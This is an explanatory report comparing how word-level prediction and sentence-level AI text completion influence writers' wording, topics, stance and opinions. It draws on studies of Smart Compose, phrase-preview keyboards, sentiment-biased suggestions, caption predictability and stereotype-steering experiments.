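# Does sentence-level AI text completion steer a writer's thinking more than word-level prediction?

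## How word prediction and sentence completion work, and what "steering" means

Predictive text suggests words a writer has not yet typed. It has long served as a typing aid, on phones and in software for people with disabilities. The writer begins a word, the software suggests the rest, and the writer can accept it with a tap to save some keystrokes. The same technique can now suggest the rest of a sentence, or several sentences. Some researchers worry that these longer suggestions change what people write and even what they believe, while single-word suggestions mostly save typing.

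Suggestions differ in size. Word prediction completes a half-typed word or offers the likely next one. A phrase suggestion offers several words that need not finish the sentence. A sentence completion finishes the current sentence or supplies a whole new one. A writer accepts a suggestion by inserting it with a tap or a key press, and it counts as accepted even if the writer rewrites it a moment later.

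### What the writer sees

On a phone, word prediction appears in the suggestion bar, a strip above the keys with three buttons that each show a word. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016), in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, built a copy of this bar for an experiment. The middle button showed the most likely word. Between words, the buttons showed suggestions for the next word, and once the writer had typed a letter or two, they showed ways to complete the current word. Tapping a button inserted its word and the space around it.

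They then added a phrase preview. Under the word on each button, the bar showed the five words most likely to follow it, in small blue type. Each tap still inserted only one word, and the preview moved forward. Someone reviewing a restaurant could tap the same button five times to get "it is a great place". The button then offered "to", and the preview continued with "go for a romantic".

Sentence completions usually appear inline, as grey text at the cursor, before the writer has accepted them. In Gmail's Smart Compose, she accepts the text by pressing Tab, or by swiping across it on an Android phone. In Word, Tab or the right arrow accepts a suggestion, and Esc or continuing to type dismisses it, according to Microsoft's *Editor text predictions in Word*.

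The writing assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an experiment modelled on these products, offered much more text. It waited until the writer had paused for 0.75 seconds, and a suggestion began to appear about 1.5 seconds into the pause. The suggestion appeared letter by letter, with random delays that imitated a person typing, and was at least two sentences long. The writer could accept it one word at a time, using Tab or a button, or ask for a different one.

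So the amount of text a tool displays can differ from the amount that one key press inserts. Participants in that experiment read two sentences but inserted them word by word, much as users of the phrase preview did. When people say that a tool "suggests sentences", they usually mean that it displays them. The worry about steering is also mostly about the display, since a writer can pick up an idea from text that she never inserts.

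### From next-word probabilities to a sentence

All of these interfaces use a language model, a program that takes the text so far and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A simple model gets these probabilities by counting. The one Arnold and colleagues used draws on 213,670 restaurant reviews to estimate what tends to follow the last four words. The system that Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe in *Gmail Smart Compose* instead uses a neural network with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trained on about eight billion English emails. It also takes in the subject line, the message the writer is answering, the writer's locale, and the date and time, which lets it suggest "Good morning" in the morning.

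For word prediction the software needs only the top of the list. To get a phrase, it appends a likely word to the text, runs the model again for the word after that, and repeats. The probability of a phrase $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a context $c$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = P(w_1 \mid c)\times P(w_2 \mid c, w_1)\times\dots\times P(w_n \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Always choosing the most likely next word can produce a poor phrase, so both systems use beam search. The program keeps a few partial phrases, tries several likely next words for each, keeps only the best results, and repeats. In Smart Compose, a candidate is complete when it reaches sentence-ending punctuation, a special end marker or a length limit. A sentence completion is therefore a chain of next-word predictions, and the method is the same whether the system suggests one word or twelve.

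Longer suggestions are less reliable. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.8, a five-word phrase has a probability of about 0.33. Smart Compose shows its best candidate only when a confidence score clears a threshold. The score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for length because long candidates would otherwise nearly always score lower than short ones. Even with that filter, accuracy drops quickly as suggestions get longer. Chen and colleagues compared suggestions with what people had written in their emails. For the fastest model they tested, one-word suggestions matched exactly 85% of the time, two-word suggestions 52%, and five-word suggestions 32%. The largest model reached 44% at five words, but it was too slow for a service that has to respond within 60 milliseconds.

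Those numbers are from 2019, and a stronger model would do better. Many of the mismatches must also be trivial, such as "see you on Thursday" for "see you Thursday". The numbers still matter here because a suggestion can change a writer's text only if it differs from what she was going to type, and mismatches were much more common among longer suggestions.

Google narrows the gap by blending in a second, small model trained on the user's own sent mail:

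$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{global}}$$

Suggestions matched what users wrote most often when $\alpha$, the weight given to the user's own emails, was 0.4, and the exact-match rate rose by about a tenth after launch. The remaining weight goes to patterns from other people's emails, so the suggestions also reflect those people's habits. In testing, a user who wrote about meeting an investor next week got the suggestion "Did you want to meet him", and one who was meeting a nurse got "her". Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

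### What the products offer in 2026

Predictive text appeared first in keyboards. Apple's *Use predictive text on iPod touch*, an older guide, describes predictions for the next word and for emoji that could replace it. Apple's current help page, *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*, describes predicting "words and phrases" and completing entire sentences with a few taps. Inline predictions have had their own switch since iOS 18. Apple lists Auto-Correction as on by default but doesn't state a default for predictive text.

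In email, Google began with Smart Reply, which offers a few short answers to an incoming message. Smart Compose followed, rolling out in autumn 2018 according to *Disable Smart Compose*, a Beloit College help page for staff and students. By the following year, Chen and colleagues reported, it was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week, though most of its suggestions were short. Smart Compose is still available. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, it offers suggestions by default in five languages, adapted to the user's style, if Gmail's "smart features" are turned on for the account.

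Microsoft, by contrast, now turns text predictions off by default. In a 2021 notice, reproduced by the news site Petri, the company said they would be on by default in Word. *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (Microsoft, 2025) announced the opposite setting for the new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web from 1 July 2025. In September 2026 another Microsoft post, *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook*, announced the same change for Word, the classic Outlook for Windows and Outlook for Mac. Users can turn the feature back on. The news site Office Watch (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the September change to customer feedback that people generally prefer to type their own text, and notes that the announcement leaves the effect on existing installations unclear.

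Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that autocomplete was limited to short completions three years earlier, whereas Gmail will now suggest entire emails. He probably means Help Me Write, which drafts a message from a short instruction. In January 2026 Google made it free to everyone, along with one-click replies that imitate the user's tone, starting with English in the United States (*Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). On 10 November Google (2026) extended Help Me Write to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite for employers and schools, again on by default.

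When Smart Compose is turned on, it shows inline suggestions without being asked, but a writer with Help Me Write turned on sees no suggested text until she opens the tool and tells it what she wants. She therefore has at least a purpose before any text appears. People who use Help Me Write seem to like the results. Fortune (2026) reports an internal Google figure that 70% of its enterprise users took its suggestion, though the figure doesn't measure how much they then rewrote.

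### Where a suggestion enters the work of writing

In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) use psychologist John Hayes's 2012 cognitive model of writing to describe what a writer is doing when a suggestion appears. The model centres on four processes. When a resident writes to her town council about a plan to close the high street to cars, the proposer comes up with an idea, such as that children could walk to school more safely. The translator puts the idea into language, "Closing the high street to cars would make the walk to school safer." The transcriber gets the words onto the screen. The evaluator judges what the other three produce and can send any of it back. Writers jump between these processes, often within a sentence, rather than going through them in order.

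Hayes surrounds these processes with the writer's goals, plan and motivation, the memory and attention she draws on, and a "task environment", which includes her tools and the text so far. A suggestion is part of that environment, and she reads and evaluates it as she would a colleague's comment.

Bhat and colleagues add the state of the writer's working memory when a suggestion appears to the model. She may have a complete idea and the words for it, an idea with half its wording, or only part of an idea. This makes the case against long suggestions much easier to state. If the resident has typed "would make the walk to school" and the keyboard offers "safer", she has already proposed the idea and translated it into words, so tapping the suggestion only saves her typing. If she has typed "Closing the high street to cars would" and stopped to think, a full sentence completion gives her an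 idea already put into words, and she only has to evaluate it.

A suggestion's length doesn't determine when it arrives. A writer who already has her whole sentence ready may ignore a long completion, while a single word may reach her when she is still hesitating. After "would", the words "help" and "hurt" lead to letters that make opposite arguments.

### Four levels of influence

In this report, a suggestion steers a writer if her text or opinion ends up closer to the suggestion than it would have been without it. This can happen at four levels, all of which can be illustrated with the resident's sentence. Without a suggestion, she writes that closing the high street to cars would make the walk to school safer.

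Suppose she accepts a completion and the sentence reads "Closing the high street to cars would improve safety on the walk to school." Only the wording has changed. With a different completion, it reads "Closing the high street to cars would clean up the air." She is still in favour, but the sentence is now about pollution instead of children's safety, so the completion has influenced the topics covered. A third completion gives "Closing the high street to cars would drive customers away from the shops." The letter now argues against the plan, so the completion has influenced the stance expressed.

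The fourth level is the writer's attitude afterwards, which can't be seen in the letter. Suppose someone asks the resident what she thinks of the plan the day after she sends her sentence about the shops. If she is less favourable to it than she would have been after writing unaided, the suggestion has also changed her opinion. Experimenters can't observe what the same person would have thought otherwise, so they compare groups. An attitude shift means that, when surveyed after writing, people who wrote with the assistant give answers closer to its side than people who wrote without it.

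An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. The resident might accept the line about the shops because she is tired, and still support the closure. She might also reject the line but start worrying about the shops. So evidence about wording cannot settle a claim about thinking. If a suggestion leads someone to write "improve safety" instead of "make safer", it has changed her wording, and it would be a stretch to claim more. Topics and stance are closer to thought, but they are still measured in the text.

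Products that suggest single words and products that suggest whole sentences also differ in much more than length. A phone's suggestion bar sits outside the text and offers three choices, often from a small model. An inline completion sits inside the text, usually offers one choice, and may come from a far larger model. If Gmail users were more swayed than phone users, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test holds the model, the task, the timing and the slant of the suggestions fixed and varies only how many words the writer sees. Arnold and colleagues came close to this in 2016 by showing or hiding the phrase preview, and found that phrases shaped reviews more than single words did. The attitude experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published in 2026 reach the fourth level, but they compare a biased autocomplete with unaided writing and with a list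 of arguments, not with one-word suggestions.

The question is whether a longer suggestion affects the writer more than a shorter one when everything else about it is the same. If it does, the extra effect may be limited to wording, or it may extend to the topics, the stance or the attitude the writer holds afterward.

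## What a suggested sentence contains that a suggested word does not

The case that longer suggestions steer writers more rests on three premises:

1. A suggested sentence makes a claim, and a suggested word usually doesn't.
2. The sentence often appears before the writer has settled on a claim of her own.
3. Taking the suggested sentence costs her less than composing one.

If all three hold, a writer will sometimes make a claim she would not have made without help, and will do so more often when the AI suggests sentences than when it suggests words.

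The first premise is mostly about language. "Closing the high street would drive customers away" can be true or false, unlike the word "would". But many sentences in ordinary email, such as "Let me know if you have any questions", claim almost nothing. How often a tool suggests a real claim, and which positions those claims support, are empirical questions.

The second premise is empirical, and engineers who build autocomplete often assume its opposite. *Chat-Ghosting* (Mishra, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) defines its task, the inline completion of messages to a chatbot, as predicting the text a user intends to type, which presupposes that the user already has a particular text in mind. But the paper also mentions users who struggle to formulate a query and might accept a suggestion at every character, and those users fit the second premise well.

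Some research suggests that writers mostly read a long suggestion when they have stopped typing, often to work out what to say. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, cite work showing that writers plan only a few words ahead and pause longer between sentences than between words. Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues (2024), in *ChaI-TeA*, cite an average gap of 718 milliseconds between typed words. Reading a twelve-word sentence takes about three seconds, so a writer who is typing steadily hardly has time to read one.

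The third premise is also empirical, and it is less obvious than it looks. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) points out that suggestions are "not cognitively free", because people have to notice them, judge them and act on them. A sentence takes longer to judge than a word, and a nearly right sentence needs editing. The interface also matters. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) explore a design in which the writer enters an assistant's revision through a predictive-text interface, so that she stays involved as the text develops. The premise is most plausible when she has no sentence in mind yet, since she would otherwise have to think of one.

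### How often a long suggestion matches

Even if all three premises hold, a suggestion can steer only when it differs from what the writer was about to type. A rough calculation shows how often a long one will. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, trained a language model on image captions for an experiment with one-word suggestions. Its top guess for the next word was right 46% of the time. If every word has an independent 46% chance of matching, the chance of six matches in a row is

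$$0.46^6 \approx 0.0095$$

or about 1%. For a twelve-word sentence it is about one in 11,000.

Independence is a simplification. Real text alternates between stock phrases, where each word gives away the next, and stretches where the writer could go almost anywhere. Suppose that half of all six-word stretches are formulaic, with an 80% chance of a match at each word, and that the other half are open, with a 12% chance. The average is still 46%, but the chance of six matches in a row is now

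$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.12^6) \approx 0.13$$

The Gmail figures from 2019 show the same pattern. For the fastest model that Chen and colleagues tested, 32% of five-word suggestions matched. If each word matched independently, the model's two-word match rate would imply only 19%. The comparison is rough because the two-word and five-word figures describe different sets of suggestions, and both sets include only those that cleared the confidence threshold. That threshold is another reason 1% is far too low for a real product.

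Still, the five-word suggestions that did match were probably mostly stock phrases, which contain little opinion to steer. Better models can narrow the gap only so far, because the text before the cursor is rarely enough to predict what the writer thinks. The resident who has typed "Closing the high street to cars would" may be about to praise the plan or attack it, and those seven words don't indicate which.

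Match rates alone don't show that phrases steer writers more than words do. At 46% accuracy, a tool that suggests one word at a time misses about three times in every six words, while a tool that suggests all six at once almost always misses, but only once. The difference in steering depends on how writers respond to the misses. Someone who has "quick" in mind and sees "good" can keep typing.

People seem to be less strict about longer suggestions. Arnold, Chang and Kalai report in *Learning to Suggest Phrases* (2017) that writers in the 2016 phrase-preview experiment accepted longer phrases that were not exactly what they had intended. Some participants said the phrases had given them ideas for new topics. Mishra and colleagues similarly consider exact match too strict a test, because users may accept a partly correct suggestion and then adjust it.

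A simulation by Goren and colleagues suggests how much the benefit of full-sentence suggestions depends on writers accepting wording that differs from their own. They took messages that people had written to chatbots without autocomplete and had nine fairly small language models suggest continuations. A simulated user accepted a suggestion only if it matched the original text exactly. When the user saw one suggestion at a time, single-word completions saved about 24% of the typing on one set of conversations, and full-sentence completions saved about 12%. When the models could suggest text of any length, 60% to 70% of the accepted suggestions were still single words.

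If real people followed that rule, sentence completion would be a poor way to save typing. It makes much more sense if people accept sentences that are close enough. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that real users might accept wording they did not have in mind, which the simulation can't capture.

In Arnold's doctoral dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (2020), 74 people reviewed a restaurant chain using the phrase-preview keyboard, which showed them 29,958 six-word suggestions. They took at least one word from 2,099 of these, or 7%. They went on to take a second word in only a third of those cases, but after that they took each further word between 56% and 67% of the time. They took all six words 107 times, which would almost never happen if each word had an independent 7% chance of being taken.

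So people who had accepted two words of a phrase tended to continue with it. The counts can't show why. The phrase may have matched what the writer already meant to say, or it may have been good enough to keep once she had started it.

### Why the likeliest phrases are generic

If writers accept suggestions that only approximate what they mean, the content of those suggestions matters. Smart Compose and the phrase-preview keyboard both use beam search, which favours ordinary phrasing.

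Suppose a reviewer has typed "The", and the model gives "food" a probability of 0.3 and "service" 0.2. A program that always picks the most likely next word picks "food". But if "was" has a probability of 0.4 after "food" and 0.7 after "service", then "service was" is the more likely phrase, at 0.14 compared with 0.12 for "food was". Beam search can find it because it keeps both openings while it compares longer phrases. The keyboard that Arnold and colleagues built in 2016 ran a beam search from each of the three most likely next words, so the phrases on its three buttons always began with different words.

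Adding a specific detail to a phrase makes it less probable, because fewer people would write it. One reviewer wants to praise the smoked aubergine and another to complain about the parking, and thousands of continuations like these each get a tiny share of the probability. If 5% of reviewers would continue "The food" with "was really good", and no other continuation is more common than 1%, the search returns "was really good", although 95% would have written something else. Even a perfect model of restaurant reviewers would lead to the same suggestion.

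Participants in the 2016 experiment called many of the suggested phrases generic or trite. In a later experiment with the same kind of keyboard, one person commented, "They definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that."

### Suggestions tuned to be accepted

A writer choosing from a list of phrases may not pick the one the model rates most likely. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, describe a reviewer who typed "the food was really tasty. it was definitely a" and then chose "nice change from", although the model rated another suggestion on the screen about 1,000 times more likely. They also contrast "I love this place", a predictable opening, with "This was truly a wonderful experience", a rarer and more enthusiastic one that a reviewer might prefer but never have thought of.

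They express the difference between predicting and suggesting in a simple model of acceptance. Let $p$ be the probability that the writer would have typed the suggested text anyway, and $D$ how desirable she finds it when she sees it. With only one suggestion on the screen, the probability $a$ that she accepts it is

$$a = \frac{p\,e^{D}}{1-p+p\,e^{D}}$$

When $D$ is zero, $a$ equals $p$. The writer accepts the text exactly as often as she would have written it, so the suggestion only saves typing. If $p$ is 0.05 and $D$ is 2, she accepts it 28% of the time. The extra 23 percentage points are cases in which the suggestion changed the text. This is a useful measure of how much suggestions steer what people write, but Arnold and colleagues used the model only to simulate writers and did not measure $D$ in real ones.

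They then tried to build a system that suggests what people accept. They would have learned little about the alternatives by always showing the most likely phrase, so they drew phrases at random with a "temperature" setting $\tau$. The program raises each word's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lowering it favors the most likely words until, close to zero, only the most likely one appears. They used $\tau = 0.5$, at which three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would come up 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

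The data came from the same 74 reviewers whose acceptances Arnold counts in his dissertation. For every suggestion, the researchers recorded how many words the writer accepted and how likely the system had been to offer that phrase. From these records they could estimate how a different system would have done:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \,\min\left\{M, \frac{h(y_i \mid x_i)}{q_i}\right\}$$

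Here $\delta_i$ is the number of words the writer accepted from phrase $y_i$ after text $x_i$, $q_i$ is the probability that the original system would offer that phrase, and $h(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the new system would. A phrase that the new system would offer three times as often as the original counts three times. The cap $M$, set to 10, keeps a few rare phrases from dominating the result.

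The researchers tuned the new system to make this estimate as high as possible. On held-out data, the tuned system scored better than both the original and a version in which they tuned only the temperature. It favoured long words and pronouns and avoided punctuation. These gains are estimates from logs, because nobody wrote with the new system.

Training a system to predict rewards suggestions that match the writer's own words, whereas tuning it for acceptance gives the same reward whether the writer would have written the phrase anyway or used it only because she saw it. Tuning for acceptance therefore favours phrases with a high $D$ without checking whether the writer agrees with them, which is why it matters to the steering argument.

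In his dissertation, Arnold warns that platforms could use the method to influence what people write without their knowledge. He also found that the method is limited in practice, because writers usually rejected suggestions that strayed far from likely text as irrelevant.

### Suggested phrases can favour one side

A phrase can be generic and still express an opinion, as "I love this place" does in a review. In their 2018 paper, Arnold and colleagues first examined whether a standard suggestion system favors positive phrases, and then whether a bias in the suggestions affects what people write.

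For the first study, they trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers at each star rating. They cut existing reviews off at some word, generated suggestions for what came next, and picked one at random. Three crowd workers then judged whether the suggested phrase or the reviewer's own next five words were more positive. They could also answer "neither", and the majority decided.

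At the beginning of a sentence, the workers judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases (62%). In the middle of a sentence, they judged it more positive in 112 of the 184 cases that were not ties (61%). With ties included, the mid-sentence share is a little under half, so the positive lean was clearly stronger at sentence beginnings.

The original reviews' star ratings help explain the difference. At the start of a sentence, the odds that workers found the original text more positive rose by roughly half with each extra star, compared with about a fifth in mid-sentence. Once a reviewer has written half a sentence, the suggestions follow her tone. Before she starts one, the system has less context and suggests something positive, whatever she thinks of the restaurant. This supports the second premise, because the suggestions were most skewed toward the positive at the point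 where a writer is most likely to be planning what to say.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 500 single-word suggestions, comparing each with the word the reviewer had written, and found no clear difference. At the beginning of sentences the workers mostly chose "neither", and in mid-sentence their votes split evenly among the three options. Phrases from the same kind of model, trained on the same kind of text, did show a visible lean.

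It isn't clear why the phrases leaned positive. The training data contained as many one-star reviews as five-star ones, and negative reviews were longer on average, so it contained more negative text than positive. Arnold and colleagues suggest that even negative reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me", and that some mention good points before complaints.

The second study tested whether positive or negative suggestions shift what people write in the same direction. Thirty-eight people each used their own phones to review four places they had visited, for a total of 152 reviews. They chose the places and gave each a star rating before writing. The phrase suggestions leaned positive for two of each person's reviews and negative for the other two.

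To slant the suggestions, the system generated 400 candidate phrases and replaced the most likely ones with more positive or more negative alternatives. Each replacement had to be at least 36% as likely as the original phrase, because people in pilot tests had ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time rather than as instructions about what to write.

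Other people then rated the positive and negative content of every sentence separately, each from 0 to 2. Positive content averaged 1.22 in reviews written with positive suggestions and 0.98 in those written with negative ones. This gap was about three quarters as large as the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Arnold and colleagues think the positive suggestions turned mildly positive sentences into clearly positive ones.

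The experiment found no significant effect on negative content. But the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average, scoring 0.07 on an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the positive ones. The experiment compared more positive suggestions with less positive ones, so it provides little evidence about what truly negative suggestions would do.

Participants also rated each place again after writing about it. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with positive suggestions and by 0.10 with negative ones, but the difference was not significant. The slant clearly affected the text, but with 38 participants the study could easily have missed a small effect on opinion.

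Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about, since the researchers asked for good and bad experiences and then asked about the sentiment of the shortcuts. A more important limit for the question of length is that everyone in the second study saw phrases. The study shows that slanted phrases change what people write, but we can't tell from it whether slanted single words would have changed it less.

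### When one word is enough

Some single words do make a claim, or come close. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a keyboard for reviewers might offer "best", "worst" or "food" after "The". "Best" and "worst" set the tone of the sentence. After "The nurse finished", the choice between "his" and "her" determines the nurse's sex. Researchers have run experiments on gendered one-word suggestions like these.

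Word prediction also has many opportunities to influence a sentence, because it offers suggestions at nearly every position, including each point where the meaning could change. A sentence completion contains choices for all of those points and presents them at once.

A writer who taps the suggested word "best" can still write "The best thing about this place is the exit." The word has influenced her, but she decides what to claim. A sentence completion can point her in the same direction, but it also supplies the rest of the sentence. To disagree, she has to delete or rework text that already reads as finished. Single words like "his" and "her" are harder to undo than "best" because the rest of the sentence is unlikely to reverse them.

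These cases also affect how to read the null result for single words in the first 2018 study. Most words in a review, such as "the" and "was", have no sentiment, so a random sample of suggestions will contain few like "best" and "worst". The average can show no lean even if those few words are mostly positive or mostly negative.

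## Experiments with one-word and phrase suggestions

Word prediction is a neutral baseline for judging sentence completion only if people write the same things with it as without it. For a long time researchers didn't know whether they did. Arnold and colleagues point out that most keyboard studies measured speed and errors while people copied a text, so the suggestions couldn't change the content. The 2016 phrase-preview experiment let people write freely, but every participant saw suggestions of some kind, so its results left open whether single-word suggestions affect content.

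### Captions with and without word prediction

Arnold and colleagues tested that possibility in 2020. They asked 109 people to caption the same 12 photographs on their own phones, which produced 1,308 captions. They asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a small bonus for the best ones. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always on the screen, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions shown only when the model's confidence in them was high, which was about half the time.

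To measure the effect on content, the researchers ran every finished caption through the language model and counted its predictable words, meaning those the keyboard would have offered before the writer typed the first letter. They could also count these words in captions written without suggestions, which gave them a baseline. Counting accepted suggestions would not have given them one, because people who see no suggestions can't accept any.

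Predictable words made up 55% of the text in captions written without suggestions, 57% when only confident suggestions appeared, and 61% when suggestions were always visible. Captions written without suggestions averaged 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, they averaged 13.9 words, 5.6 of them unpredictable. The difference of 1.1 unpredictable words has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.6. Captions also had about 0.4 more predictable words, but the confidence interval for that increase just includes zero. So the captions became more predictable mostly because writers used fewer words that the model would not have predicted.

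Arnold and colleagues think the suggestions changed captions in two ways. Sometimes a writer accepts a suggested word in place of the one she would have used, which leaves the caption the same length. Looking at a photograph of a baseball player, she might have written "hitter", but the keyboard suggests "man" and she takes it. At other times she skips a word because the keyboard suggests the one she was going to write after it, which makes the caption shorter. She is about to type "green" in "a green tennis court", but sees "tennis" and taps it, leaving out "green".

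*Predictive text systems change what we write*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, includes a pair of captions that looks like an example of skipping. With suggestions hidden, one participant described "an old brown train pulling away from a small train station" beside a baby blue building. With suggestions shown, another wrote "a train pulling into a quaint train station". If the keyboard suggests "train" right after "a", a writer who taps it skips the place where "old brown" would have gone.

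Two captions of a beach photograph seem to show both effects. Without suggestions, one participant wrote "numerous kids and accompanying grownups fly colorful animal shaped kites at the beach". With them, another wrote "people standing on a beach flying colorful kites". The second caption has "people" in place of the kids and grownups, and it leaves out the kites' animal shapes. But different participants wrote the two captions in each pair, so part of the contrast is the difference between two people. In the train pair, for example, one participant described the train as arriving and the other described it as leaving.

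The averages are better evidence. Captions written with constant suggestions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives than unaided ones, and colour words accounted for nearly half of the difference. The researchers also checked the 436 unaided captions to estimate how often a keyboard might prompt someone to skip a word. In 69% of them, the keyboard would have offered the word after next at least once. "Red" and "white" were among the words writers would most often have had the chance to skip. The researchers thought of both analyses after seeing the data, and the second doesn't show how often writers would have skipped a word when given the chance.

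Seeing particular words on the screen seems to have changed what people found worth writing. Suggestions make some words easier to enter, but saving effort doesn't seem to explain these results on its own. People who had to type every letter would have saved the most effort by writing short captions, yet they wrote the longest ones.

Most of the change was in wording, but some was in the topics covered, as when a caption left out a building. Still, a writer who left out "brown" presumably noticed that the train was brown.

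The suggestions also made typing faster overall, especially for slow typists, although some of the fastest typists slowed down. Of the 124 captions with typos, 73 were written without suggestions and 24 with suggestions always visible. People also rated both mental and physical effort about one point higher on a seven-point scale when they had no suggestions.

At the end, each participant chose the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, for specificity and for speed. The keyboard with constant suggestions got 206 of the 327 votes, and the one without suggestions got 20. Even if all 20 were for specificity, fewer than one in five participants thought they were most specific when writing unaided. Yet the unaided captions had more adjectives and more words that the model could not predict. Participants do not seem to have noticed how the suggestions affected their captions.

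The effect may be smaller on an ordinary phone. Arnold and colleagues trained their model on image captions, so its suggestions suited the task unusually well. The software also encouraged 48 participants to repeat a practice round because they had ignored the suggestions, and this may have led them to use suggestions more in the real task. The researchers say the results may not apply to persuasive writing or to anything longer than a sentence.

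Substitution and skipping both depend on a suggestion appearing before the writer begins the word. In his dissertation, Arnold therefore recommends that keyboards let people turn off whole-word suggestions and keep completions for words they have started. He argues that a writer who has typed the first letter probably has a specific word in mind. The change would require at most one extra tap per word and would greatly reduce the keyboard's influence.

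### When the suggested word decides a fact

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked people to continue seven short stories on a web page that imitated a phone keyboard. One story began "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Of the 414 participants in the final analysis, 74 wrote without suggestions. The other 340 saw up to three single-word suggestions at a time from Llama 2, a Meta language model.

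For each story, the researchers instructed the model to suggest words that either fitted a stereotype or went against it. One writer might see "he" suggested for the doctor, and another might see "she". In two versions of a wedding story, the stereotype was that Joe would marry a woman and Sherry would marry a man. A second language model then labelled the characters in the finished stories, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

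The table shows how many stereotypical characters people wrote for each one that went against the stereotype.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

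Anti-stereotypical suggestions had a large effect. People writing unaided created about six male doctors for every female one, but the numbers were nearly equal when the suggestions made the doctor a woman. The shift was statistically significant for every character except Joe's partner. A doctor's sex is part of the story's content, so these one-word suggestions changed what people wrote about as well as their wording.

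Stereotypical suggestions, by contrast, made no significant difference anywhere. Most people would have written about a male doctor anyway, so a suggested "he" mostly saved them typing. The apparent jump for presidents, from 14.7 to 34.3, is based on very few stories, because hardly anyone in either group wrote about a female president.

Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, stereotypical characters still outnumbered the others, because the starting point was so lopsided that a large shift could not reverse it. People also resisted these suggestions in the detective story, where they were significantly less likely to accept a word that would make the partner a woman than one that would make the partner a man.

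Baumler and Daumé estimated what this resistance would mean for a keyboard designed to match reality. Women made up 26.3% of US detectives in 2023. If the keyboard suggested a woman that often, about 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, it would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time. These estimates assume that the effect is linear between the two extremes tested and that the keyboard picks one sex for each story. Baumler and Daumé suspect that "she" would have even less effect if "he" appeared next to it, as it might on a real phone.

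### The same suggestions with and without a preview

Word prediction therefore has effects of its own. Arnold and colleagues designed the 2016 experiment to test whether phrase suggestions have larger ones. Twenty students came to a lab and named four restaurants they had recently visited. They then reviewed each one on an iPod Touch in at least 70 words, with a reward offered for good reviews. Because they chose the restaurants first, they could not pick ones that suited the suggestions.

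Each student wrote two reviews with the phrase preview showing and two with it hidden. Nothing else about the keyboard changed. Both versions showed the same three words on the buttons, and tapping one button repeatedly inserted the same phrase. Without the preview, though, a student saw only one word of the phrase at a time.

| Measure | Preview hidden | Preview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted from suggestions | 28% | 45% |
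| Words on offer when the writer entered them | 51% | 63% |
| Words on offer that the writer typed out anyway | 44% | 28% |
| Average run of words taken from one button | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Typing speed, in words per minute | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| "Helped me think of how to say it", from 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| "Helped me think of what to say", from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The rise from 28% to 45% combines two changes. With the preview showing, students were more willing to tap a word that was on offer instead of typing it out, which only affects how the word gets onto the screen. But they also wrote more words that were on offer in the first place, and that is a change in the text. The share of inserted words is the product of the two:

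$$\text{share inserted} = \text{share on offer} \times \text{share tapped when on offer}$$

For the hidden preview this gives $0.51 \times 0.56 \approx 0.29$, and for the visible one $0.63 \times 0.72 \approx 0.45$, both within a percentage point of the reported figures. If only the willingness to tap had changed, the share would have risen to $0.51 \times 0.72 \approx 0.37$. The remaining eight points come from the change in the text. Calculating the effect of the text first attributes about seven points to it. So between 40% and 50% of the extra insertions come from writers using different words, and the rest come from writers tapping words they would otherwise have typed.

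The steering result is therefore the smaller-looking difference, 63% with phrases against 51% with single words, or about eight words in a 70-word review. In the caption experiment, going from no suggestions to constant one-word suggestions raised the share of predictable words by six percentage points. Here, going from single words to phrases raised a very similar measure by twelve. The tasks, models and participants differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the extra effect of phrases is trivial compared with the effect of single words.

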